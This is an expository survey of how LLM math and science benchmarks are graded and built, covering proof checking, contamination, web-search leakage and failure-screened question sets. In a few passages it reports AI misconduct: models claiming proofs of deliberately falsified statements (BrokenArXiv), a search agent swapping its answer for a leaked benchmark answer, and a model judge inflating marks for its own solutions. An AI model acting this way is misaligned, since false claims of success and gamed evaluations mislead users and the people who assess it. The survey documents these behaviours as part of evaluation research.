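Two models with nearly the same score on a final-answer benchmark can differ greatly in how well they justify their answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for full solutions to 112 final-answer problems from MathArena. Experienced olympiad contestants then judged the reasoning behind the correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, and o3 had a correct proof for just 59.5% of its answers.

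The graders also made mistakes. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Some of Gemini's 8% may therefore be sound proofs that a grader rejected, but a 5% error rate could not explain the drop for o3.

The largest gap comes from the inequality problems. Sheng and colleagues used one judge to check the final answer and four to check the reasoning for conclusions drawn from a few test cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. Requiring solutions to pass all five lowered scores by up to 65.5 percentage points across 29 models, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Judging errors may explain some of the drop, since the calculation judge was right only 71% of the time on a set of solutions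 labelled by people. Still, the format makes it easy to skip the proof, because testing a few values often reveals the constant.

Newer models seem to do much better, at least in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 solutions where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the correct answer, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them.

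These rates range from about 1% to well over half, depending on the models, the problems and how strict the markers were, so there is no standard correction for final-answer scores. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared the two kinds of marking on 45 research-level questions. Final-answer scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human graders' marks for progress on the proof, which makes them a useful but rough guide to proof ability.

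### Marking schemes for partial solutions

Some olympiad examiners publish the schemes they use to mark long answers. HiPhO has official schemes for seven of its 13 exam papers. A program, backed up by a language model, first checks the final answer. A language model then awards points for the steps listed in the scheme, and the problem's score is the higher of the two results.

This helps a model that sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line. It doesn't penalize lucky answers, because a correct final answer gets full marks however the model reached it. Yu and colleagues say this follows the practice of human examiners.

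*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies official marking schemes more strictly to competitions in physics and chemistry. An answer that looks right may get few points if the working does not support it. To test their model judges, the team had olympiad medallists mark five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within one point of the medallists' total for every model, on exams worth 30 and 60 points. However, the team had tuned the marking system on the same answers, so the agreement may be weaker on other exams.

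Both benchmarks also keep sub-questions that depend on earlier ones. HiPhO copies the relevant earlier material into each problem and labels the parts. ScienceArena gives the model one part at a time and leaves its earlier answers in view, without correcting them. If an early answer is wrong, the model can still earn points for later work that follows from it, as long as it wrote down a definite intermediate result.

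This produced higher scores than asking for the whole solution at once in all 16 combinations of four models and four exams. The gains varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 242.4 to 302.1 out of 320 on the Chinese physics olympiad, while GPT-5.5 gained less than half a point out of 60 on the international chemistry olympiad. The way builders present dependent questions therefore affects the score.

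### Checking constructions with a program

A program can check a construction without knowing the answer in advance. For the matrix problem, it confirms the size, the zeros on the diagonal, the positive entries and the rank. MathConstruct has a checker like this for each of its 121 problems, which the team selected from about 3,500 in competition archives. Most of the problems they read did not suit the format, so this method recovers only a small part of what final-answer benchmarks leave out. The checkers can also have bugs, and in September 2025 the team dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for five others.

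A full solution may require a proof as well as a valid object. In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, the task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) requires models to give a proof and a tiling of a smaller, 25 × 25 grid. For an n × n grid where n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which is 32 for the smaller grid. A program can easily confirm that a tiling with 32 tiles fits the rules, but someone has to read the proof to confirm that 31 are too few.

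ComBench has 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, half of which require a construction as well as a proof. A judge gives the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a program accepts or rejects the construction. A failed construction lowers a proof mark of 6 or 7 but doesn't change a lower mark. The builders chose this rule after reading high-scoring proofs whose constructions failed. Many of these proofs asserted that an object existed without fully specifying it.

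Models that write good proofs are not always the best at constructions. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall average, 65.4%, and scored well above Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on problems that required only a proof. But Kimi scored higher on construction problems when each model's best of four attempts counted. A benchmark that excluded constructions would not have shown Kimi's advantage on them.

### Official juries and the USAMO scores

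Some competitions have let their own examiners mark models' work. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition, a proof contest for undergraduates, accepted six sets of solutions from MathArena, and the official jury marked them knowing that models had written them. The best set, from a DeepSeek system, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants. The jury of another undergraduate contest, Miklós Schweitzer 2025, marked one set without knowing that a model had written it. Official juries apply the same standard to models as to people, but they are available only once a year and mark very few problems, 12 in the case of the Putnam.

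For the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has only six problems, the MathArena team marked the solutions themselves. In 2025, the best model released before the competition scored just under 5%. Models were already doing well on AIME, so this was strong evidence at the time that final-answer benchmarks overstated what models could do. But GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Although the problems and marking procedure changed between the two years, neither change could account for a rise of more than 90 points.

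The 2026 procedure was also cheaper. Three models marked each proof, and people then reviewed all the solutions. The models' combined marks were very close to the final marks, but individual models were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own solutions 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after human review, and gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 66.1%, compared with 47.0%. Better model judges, with some human checking, have made the cost of marking a weaker reason to leave proofs out.

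Unlike final-answer problems, proof tasks can also reveal whether a model will claim to have proved a false statement. For a test called BrokenArXiv, MathArena's team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time and claimed to have a proof the rest of the time.

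## Excluding problems a model may already have seen

Benchmark builders also try to exclude problems a model may already have seen, because it could answer them from memory. The risk is high for textbook and competition problems, which people often post online with their solutions. Builders can look for sources that are not available as text, search training data for similar problems, use problems written after a model's training, alter the problems, or keep them private. None of these methods is fully reliable, and a model with web access can also find answers during the test.

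### How contamination raises a score

A model that has trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer, or follow remembered steps, without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can add to a score. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) several copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks, each repeated three times.

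The contaminated copy averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, and the clean copy averaged 42.47%. On AIME 2025, the contaminated copy scored 40% and the clean one 21.67%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 60% on AIME 2025. Someone who saw only the scores could therefore have mistaken the contaminated copy for a model with more or better training.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined whether such gains carry over to other tests by comparing each contaminated benchmark with a control benchmark. Training on reworded problems from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as short stories, raised accuracy on MuSR by up to 22 points but left the control score flat. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised both. But in programming, gains on one benchmark extended to another, so contaminated training can sometimes teach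 a wider skill.

### Asking models to finish a problem

Most companies do not publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The test covered several benchmarks, including MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

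One of those problems asks, for how many integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1. Given only the words up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and solved it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

When the models saw the first 60% of each problem, they completed these shares word for word:

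| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though it had not seen the whole question.

Contamination may also explain why Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when they were trained with random rewards. Several teams had found this using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, so no model could have seen them, and only rewards for correct answers produced steady gains. They concluded that the random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve what it had memorised.

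A model can also complete a problem correctly because the ending is easy to predict. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens, using seven open models and the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. AIME 2026 is newer than all seven models, and AIME 2025 is newer than four of them. Given the first 60% of each problem, no model completed any of them exactly. Given the first 80%, the models completed 8.6%, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left. The 54.6% result for MATH-500 is therefore still good evidence of contamination. Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.67% of AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80% of each, but that result is not good evidence of contamination.

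The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the new model completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly. Anand suggests that fine-tuning may remove the memory of the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit of having seen the problems. This is unproven, but it is a good reason not to treat a low completion rate as proof that a model hasn't seen them.

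### Sources that are not available as text

SciBench's builders preferred problems that were hard to find online as text. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rely partly on the same defence for PutnamGAP, which contains 1,051 Putnam competition problems from 1938 to 2024. Most of the pre-2017 problems come from four books that they describe as available only as scans, and they argue that ordinary web crawls would not have picked up accurate text copies. However, their reference list includes an e-book edition of the volume for 2001 to 2016.

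Good OCR weakens this defence, as it does for SciBench. Hao and colleagues used OCR to convert the scans to LaTeX, then released the text. Problems also circulate outside the books that collect them. At least two earlier benchmarks, PutnamBench and Putnam-AXIOM, included Putnam problems. A print-only source probably works best when the book is obscure.

### Searching training data for similar problems

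When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it. Anand searched the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough. The search found matches for 183 of 346 problems (52.9%). A stricter search for 25 words found matches for 77 of 219 (35.2%). Few of the matching passages appeared in a large collection of general web text, so most of the exposure probably came from data chosen for its mathematical content. The public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports similar searches for many benchmarks and several open collections of training text.

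An exact search misses reworded problems. "How many divisors of 24 are greater than 1?" is the same question as the one about 2²⁴, but the two share almost no phrases. A search for similar wording can instead match problems that are actually different, because changing 2²⁴ to 2²⁵ changes only one digit but gives a different answer.

Olmo 3's developers made a serious effort to remove duplicates of benchmark problems from its training data, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found that reworded versions were still widespread. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on a realistic number of these duplicates also raised accuracy on other problems from the same benchmark. Removing only the problems with known duplicates would therefore leave scores somewhat inflated. The researchers recommend training a small model to recognise duplicates, which they think would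 work better than a fixed similarity threshold. Such a filter still needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models.

### Problems written after a model's training

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on new competitions, usually within hours or days of each event. This also prevents developers from choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems, a less direct kind of contamination.

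To check for contamination, researchers compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, each of which has 30 problems. A model might do better on the 2024 edition because it was easier, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. They plotted a line showing what contestants at the same percentile scored in each year. If contestants at one percentile got 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, a model that got 60% in 2025 should get about 65% in 2024, and only a score above that would suggest contamination.

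Many models were above the line, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model in the Qwen family, was about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller for the 2024 and 2025 HMMT competitions. HMMT is less prominent, and its problems are probably less common in training data.

The adjustment assumes that an exam that is harder for people is equally harder for models, which may not be true. Across the four 2025 competitions in the study, models averaged 68.6% on number theory but only 48.8% on combinatorics, so a year with more combinatorics could be unusually hard for them. Thirty problems is also a small sample. The team reports a margin of about 9 points either way for a score near 50%, but this treats four attempts at each problem as 120 independent answers. If a model always gave the same answer to the same problem, the margin would be about 18 points. Having many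 models above the line adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all faced the same problems.

Still, contamination is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. It fits both the smaller difference on HMMT and the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model completed six AIME 2024 problems word for word and none from AIME 2025.

A model can score lower on new problems for reasons other than contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model whose training data ended in July 2024. The model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025. The main difference was that it finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but 36.7% of the new ones. Every finished answer on AIME 2025 was correct. The researchers conclude that the new problems were harder or less familiar,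 and that memorised answers were not the main cause of the gap. But remembering part of a solution could also help a model finish, so the completion rates do not rule out contamination.

New competition problems are not always original, even though organisers check for this. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research and found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. This means that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must also divide 56. The only possible bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. The team found a Quora question about which bases make b + 7 a divisor of 9b + 7, which is nearly the whole problem. Most of the nine problems were easier ones, and the team did not think they affected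 the overall results.

A problem set also stays new for only a short time. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI released the model six months after the competition, so its training data could have included the problems. MathArena's leaderboard marks models released after a competition. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models saturated the original competitions within a year and that MathArena replaced AIME and HMMT with their 2026 editions.

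### Altered versions of old problems

Builders can also change an old problem so that a memorised answer or wording no longer helps. For PutnamGAP, Hao and colleagues made five new versions of each of the 1,051 problems. Four only rename the variables, so the mathematics and the answer stay the same. In a 1938 problem about a buoy, these four versions replace r, the radius, with "radius", an unrelated word ("monument"), a misleading one ("perimeterlength") and a meaningless string of letters.

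The fifth version rewrites the problem, keeping the plan of the solution but changing the setting and the answer. OpenAI's o3 broke the official solution into steps, described the method used in each, and applied the same methods to a new mathematical object. It then turned the result back into a problem. Five o3 judges all had to approve each rewrite twice in a row. People then checked a tenth of the approved rewrites and found no serious errors.

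All 18 models did worse on the rewrites. These are the results for five of them, with the four renamed versions averaged:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 73.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 56.7% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 49.2% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 22.1% | 13.8% |

Memorisation could produce this pattern, because a recalled answer is still right after a renaming but wrong after a rewrite. Fragility could also produce it, if a model can solve the original by reasoning but fails when the details change. Hao and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the weakness as a failure to carry a plan into a new setting. Their argument about scanned books partly supports this, because if most of the original problems were absent from training data, memorising them could not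 explain much of the drop.

The rewrites may also just be harder. In the original buoy problem, the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. In the rewritten version, the ratio x is the solution of 15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0, or about 1.552, which is much messier to work out. The researchers used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to compare the difficulty of the two problems in every pair, without indicating which was the original. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as unchanged.

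On the 537 unchanged pairs, the 18 models' average score fell from 21.49% to 18.06%, a drop of 3.4 points. The average drop on the full set was about 10 points, so difficulty probably accounts for much of that larger drop. The remaining 3.4 points could come from memorisation, fragility or differences in difficulty that the judge missed. Rewriting problems that are newer than the models could separate the first two, since fragility should lower scores on those problems as well but memorisation should not.

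Altering problems also gives incomplete protection. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem usually requires the same reasoning as the original, so a model trained on the original solution still has an advantage.

### Private problem sets

Keeping a benchmark private should prevent contamination if model developers cannot see it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI, only partly meets this condition because OpenAI funded it and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and the solutions to 237 of them at the time. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the remaining problems and solutions.

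If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the material the company had. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch withheld. But on Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results give no clear sign of contamination, but they could easily miss a moderate effect. Epoch withheld only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, so the 95% range for the 10-point difference is roughly −4 to +25 points. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so only the Tier 4 comparison uses problems the company had never seen. The tests also predate the corrected version of FrontierMath, released on 12 June 2026 and described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

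Later scores make OpenAI's access less important on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which allows only about one failure. If Epoch was still withholding the same problems, the model must have solved nearly all of those too.

Private problems can still overlap with published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and it considers looking up papers legitimate. Finding the preprint was good research, but the author meant the problem to test a different ability.

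Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check results on private benchmarks and that selective access favours some companies. Writing new problems is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions across many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

### Finding answers through web search

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if it never trained on them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents made by Perplexity on HLE and two other benchmarks. On about 3.4% of HLE questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face that included the answers. In one case, an agent replaced the answer it had worked out with the one it found. Dataset owners can require users to request access, but anyone granted access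 can upload an open copy.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Few questions were affected, so the drop lowers the overall HLE score by at most about half a point. Other websites may leak answers too. HLE scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages published before the benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages had helped.

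The problem can be much worse for questions taken from exams, because students and test-preparation sites repost them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the items. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam-based benchmark.

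The researchers estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4 percentage points, but this figure is uncertain. It comes from comparing the agent's score on 149 HLE questions (24.83%) with its score on those where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses (20.78%). The gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. The agent found the full answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

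A model that finds a leaked answer may have been able to solve the problem without it. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and identified 11 questions that a group of agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

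Evaluators can block known sources and publish search logs so that others can look for leaks, but a list of blocked sites will always be incomplete. MathArena turns off web search for its questions based on recent research papers, since the papers contain the answers. This makes the test less like real research, where mathematicians search the literature all the time.

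## Keeping only the problems that models fail

Many problems may be too easy to be useful even if models have never seen them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT in 2026, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions, mostly from exams. Of these, 1,448 were answered correctly by all twelve models and 107 by none, so about half the questions showed no difference between the models.

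Some benchmark builders run a few strong models on a pool of candidate problems and keep only the ones the models get wrong. This takes much less work than writing harder problems. But a model's correct answer is also marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so this method keeps faulty problems along with hard ones.

### How MathArena built Apex

In August 2025, MathArena's team built a benchmark called Apex by keeping only problems that models failed. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, they searched that year's competitions by hand, mainly through the Art of Problem Solving community, for problems that looked too hard for the best models. Many of these competitions asked for proofs, and the team rewrote those problems to have a final answer if that did not make them much easier.

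Grok 4 (xAI), GPT-5 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and GLM 4.5 (an open Chinese model) then each attempted every candidate four times. A problem entered Apex only if all 16 attempts failed, which left 12 problems. Another 48 went into a second set, the Apex Shortlist.

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives two versions of the rule for including a problem in the Shortlist. In the main text, at least one model must have failed to solve the problem. In the appendix, one failed attempt is enough. A problem that every model solved on three of its four attempts would qualify under the appendix's rule but not the main text's.

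Keeping a problem only if all sixteen attempts fail is a strict screen. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, a sound problem is kept with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. At a 10% chance, it is kept about 19% of the time. A problem with a wrong reference answer is kept unless an attempt happens to produce that same wrong answer.

The team therefore checked the selected problems by hand for errors or ambiguities that would make them impossible to solve. The check seems to have worked, since by spring 2026 the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. A model that reasons correctly will rarely arrive at a wrong reference answer, so probably no more than two or three of the 12 Apex problems are faulty. This argument is weaker if the newer models had seen the answers, because a model that memorised a wrong reference answer would still be marked correct.

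### The share of faulty survivors

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses a short formula for the share of survivors that are faulty. Suppose a builder starts with N problems. Let π be the share with wrong reference answers, c the share of those faulty problems that survive the screen, and f the share of all problems that survive. Then πN problems are faulty at the start, πcN of them survive, and fN problems survive in total. The faulty share of the survivors is

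θ = πcN / fN = πc/f.

The screen raises the share of faulty problems whenever faulty problems survive it more often than problems in general (c > f).

Suppose 300 of 10,000 problems have wrong reference answers, so π is 3%, and the filter keeps 90% of these faulty problems but only 5% of the sound ones. Then 270 faulty problems and 485 sound ones remain, 755 in total, so f is 7.55%. The formula gives θ = 0.03 × 0.9 / 0.0755, which means about 36% of the remaining problems are faulty.

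The screen removed 9,215 sound problems but only 30 of the 300 faulty ones, so the share of faulty problems is twelve times higher. Screening with stronger models raises that share further. If only 1% of the sound problems remained, there would be 97 of them, and the 270 faulty problems would make up 74% of the benchmark.

Checking the remaining problems by hand helps, but the check has to be thorough. If reviewers in the original example found 80% of the faulty problems and rejected no sound ones, 54 of the 539 problems left would be faulty. That is 10%, still more than three times the share of faulty problems before the screen.

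### What happened with images

Guo measured this effect with image classifiers, models that choose a category for a picture. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, and the label served as the reference answer. Two earlier projects had people recheck the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could apply a screen and count the wrong labels among the images that remained.

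| Screen | Share of images surviving | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 11.1% |
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Rearranging the formula gives c = θf/π, so about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest screen. The rest dropped out because at least one of the 66 classifiers chose the same wrong label. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images survived, so a wrongly labelled image was roughly 12 times as likely to remain. The faulty share can therefore rise sharply even when the screen removes most of the faulty items.

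The 61% figure depends on which project's recheck is treated as correct. The two projects agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images. With the other project's labels, the share of wrong labels still rises, from 15.7% to 69%. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could identify, which is what a builder would hope to find.

Some hard images remain after cleaning. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled category according to both rechecks. A separate group of 36 classifiers averaged 22% accuracy on the full set and 44% on the cleaned one. Wrong labels and images with several objects had made the full set look much harder than it was.

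Keeping only the problems that models fail doesn't always leave a benchmark with unusually many errors. ImageNet-A was built from natural images that a standard classifier got wrong, and people then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator relabelled a sample for Guo without seeing any model's output, and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images that could be decided (95% range 5% to 16%). That is not measurably higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, but the annotator could not decide on another 60 images, which leaves some doubt.

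The human selection may explain the good result. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's screen to ordinary ImageNet images without that selection, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. But the two sets of images came from different sources, so the comparison does not prove that the selection caused the good result.

All of this evidence comes from images, and c and f could be quite different for language models solving physics or mathematics problems. Guo's closest dataset to text is VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each with short written answers from ten people. For 19% of all the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that six models all failed, that share was 66%. Disagreement between people doesn't mean the official answer is wrong, though it often makes a question a poor test. Guo is still preparing a companion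 study of reference answers in text benchmarks.

### Exam questions that every model misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal's results show which medical questions would remain if a benchmark kept only those that models fail, although they did not build such a benchmark. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reference answers to 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Those 65 questions are about 61% of the ones every model missed, but only 2% of the whole collection.

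The match with Guo's 61% is a coincidence, because "outdated or ambiguous" is a broader category than a wrong label. Claude, which made the judgement, is itself a language model and may share some of the other models' mistakes. The study does not give an error rate for the questions that models answered correctly, so it is unknown how much higher the rate is among those they failed. Still, if Claude was right about even half of the 65, a benchmark made from these 107 questions would be badly flawed.

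Wrong reference answers accounted for less of the problem in a smaller set of statistics exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam papers. It found two wrong reference answers among 73 questions, both in a high-school exam. One of the two questions asked for the names of three sampling methods, and its reference answer swapped the first two. The other questions that nearly every model missed were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see. Questions that refer to an unseen question also survive a screen because they are faulty, even though their reference answers are right.

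Screens can also change what a benchmark measures by favouring one type of question. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) identifies 15 questions that all 60 models in the study got wrong. Most asked for the best or most appropriate answer. One asked which two statements best describe how a software development model affects security testing. The paper attributes these failures to the models' difficulty ranking the options without more context, but it also recommends clearer wording for human candidates. A benchmark made from the 15 questions would measure agreement with the exam board about which answer is best much more than general knowledge of software testing.

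### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also used a failure screen. Contributors had to try each question on leading models before submitting it, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Several groups have since checked the results.

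The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human experts. The final public set has 2,500. If each attempt was a different question, f, the share of questions that passed the screen, was about 19%. The real value is uncertain because contributors could have tried several versions of one question. With f at 19%, if 5% of the original questions had wrong answers and all of these passed the screen, the formula would give an error rate of about 27% among the questions that reached the reviewers.

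The reviewers were well placed to remove faulty questions, but they did not have to verify a question's full rationale if this would take more than five minutes. That is very little time to check a specialised question that several models have already failed.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points). The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

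One of the disputed questions was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published accounts of the noble gases in terrestrial matter. A model that gave the sensible answer, radon, would be marked wrong, making the question more likely to be kept.

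FutureHouse blamed the requirement that contributors write questions models could not answer, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused both the writers and the reviewers. Its own method relied partly on its literature-search software, which could miss an obscure source that supports an answer. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

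Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures in a revised version of their paper. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. They argued that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level benchmarks and that experts often disagree about complex health questions.

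They also showed that the result depends on how many reviewers must object before a question counts as faulty. When one objection was enough, the 18% rose to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result, so part of the dispute is about this threshold. Requiring more than one objection protects sound questions from a reviewer's mistake, but it can also leave a faulty question unflagged if only one reviewer knows the topic well enough to see the problem.

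Even by the lower figure, experts disputed nearly one in five answers in these subjects. It is unclear how many of those disputed answers are due to the screen, because questions that the models solved never reached expert review, and so there is no error rate from before the screen for comparison. The builders ran a bug bounty after release to find more errors, and other researchers later produced a rechecked version called HLE-Verified. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists a refined set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

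### Bias against the models in the screen

A failure screen also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve half of 100 sound problems, and whether A solves a problem is unrelated to whether B does. If a builder screens the problems with A alone, 50 remain. A scores zero on them, while B scores about 50%.

The gap is usually smaller than this because models tend to fail on many of the same problems. If A and B failed on exactly the same ones, both would score zero. Models that resemble A, perhaps because the same company trained them on similar data, are therefore likely to lose more points from the screen than unrelated models.

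Models used to screen problems usually score above zero when tested again, because they can sometimes solve problems they failed during screening. A model that solves a problem one time in ten may fail it several times during screening and then answer it correctly in the next test. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, although both were used in the screening. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. They warn against treating small differences near zero as progress.

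The first models released after a screen also have an advantage over the models used in it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the HLE screen, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Some of its lead over o1 may reflect better reasoning, but the screen had already removed the questions that o1 could solve. A fairer comparison would include only models that were not used to screen the questions.

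Apex screened its problems with models from four developers, which spreads the disadvantage among those four. Anthropic had no model in the screen, so a Claude model from the same period would have had an advantage over GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Shortlist reduces this bias because it includes problems that some of the screening models solved.

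## Converting printed pages into text

Benchmark builders have to convert the pages of a book or competition booklet into text before a model can attempt the problems. A conversion error can spoil a sound problem, and a filter that selects problems models get wrong will tend to keep the spoiled version.

### From the scanned page to LaTeX

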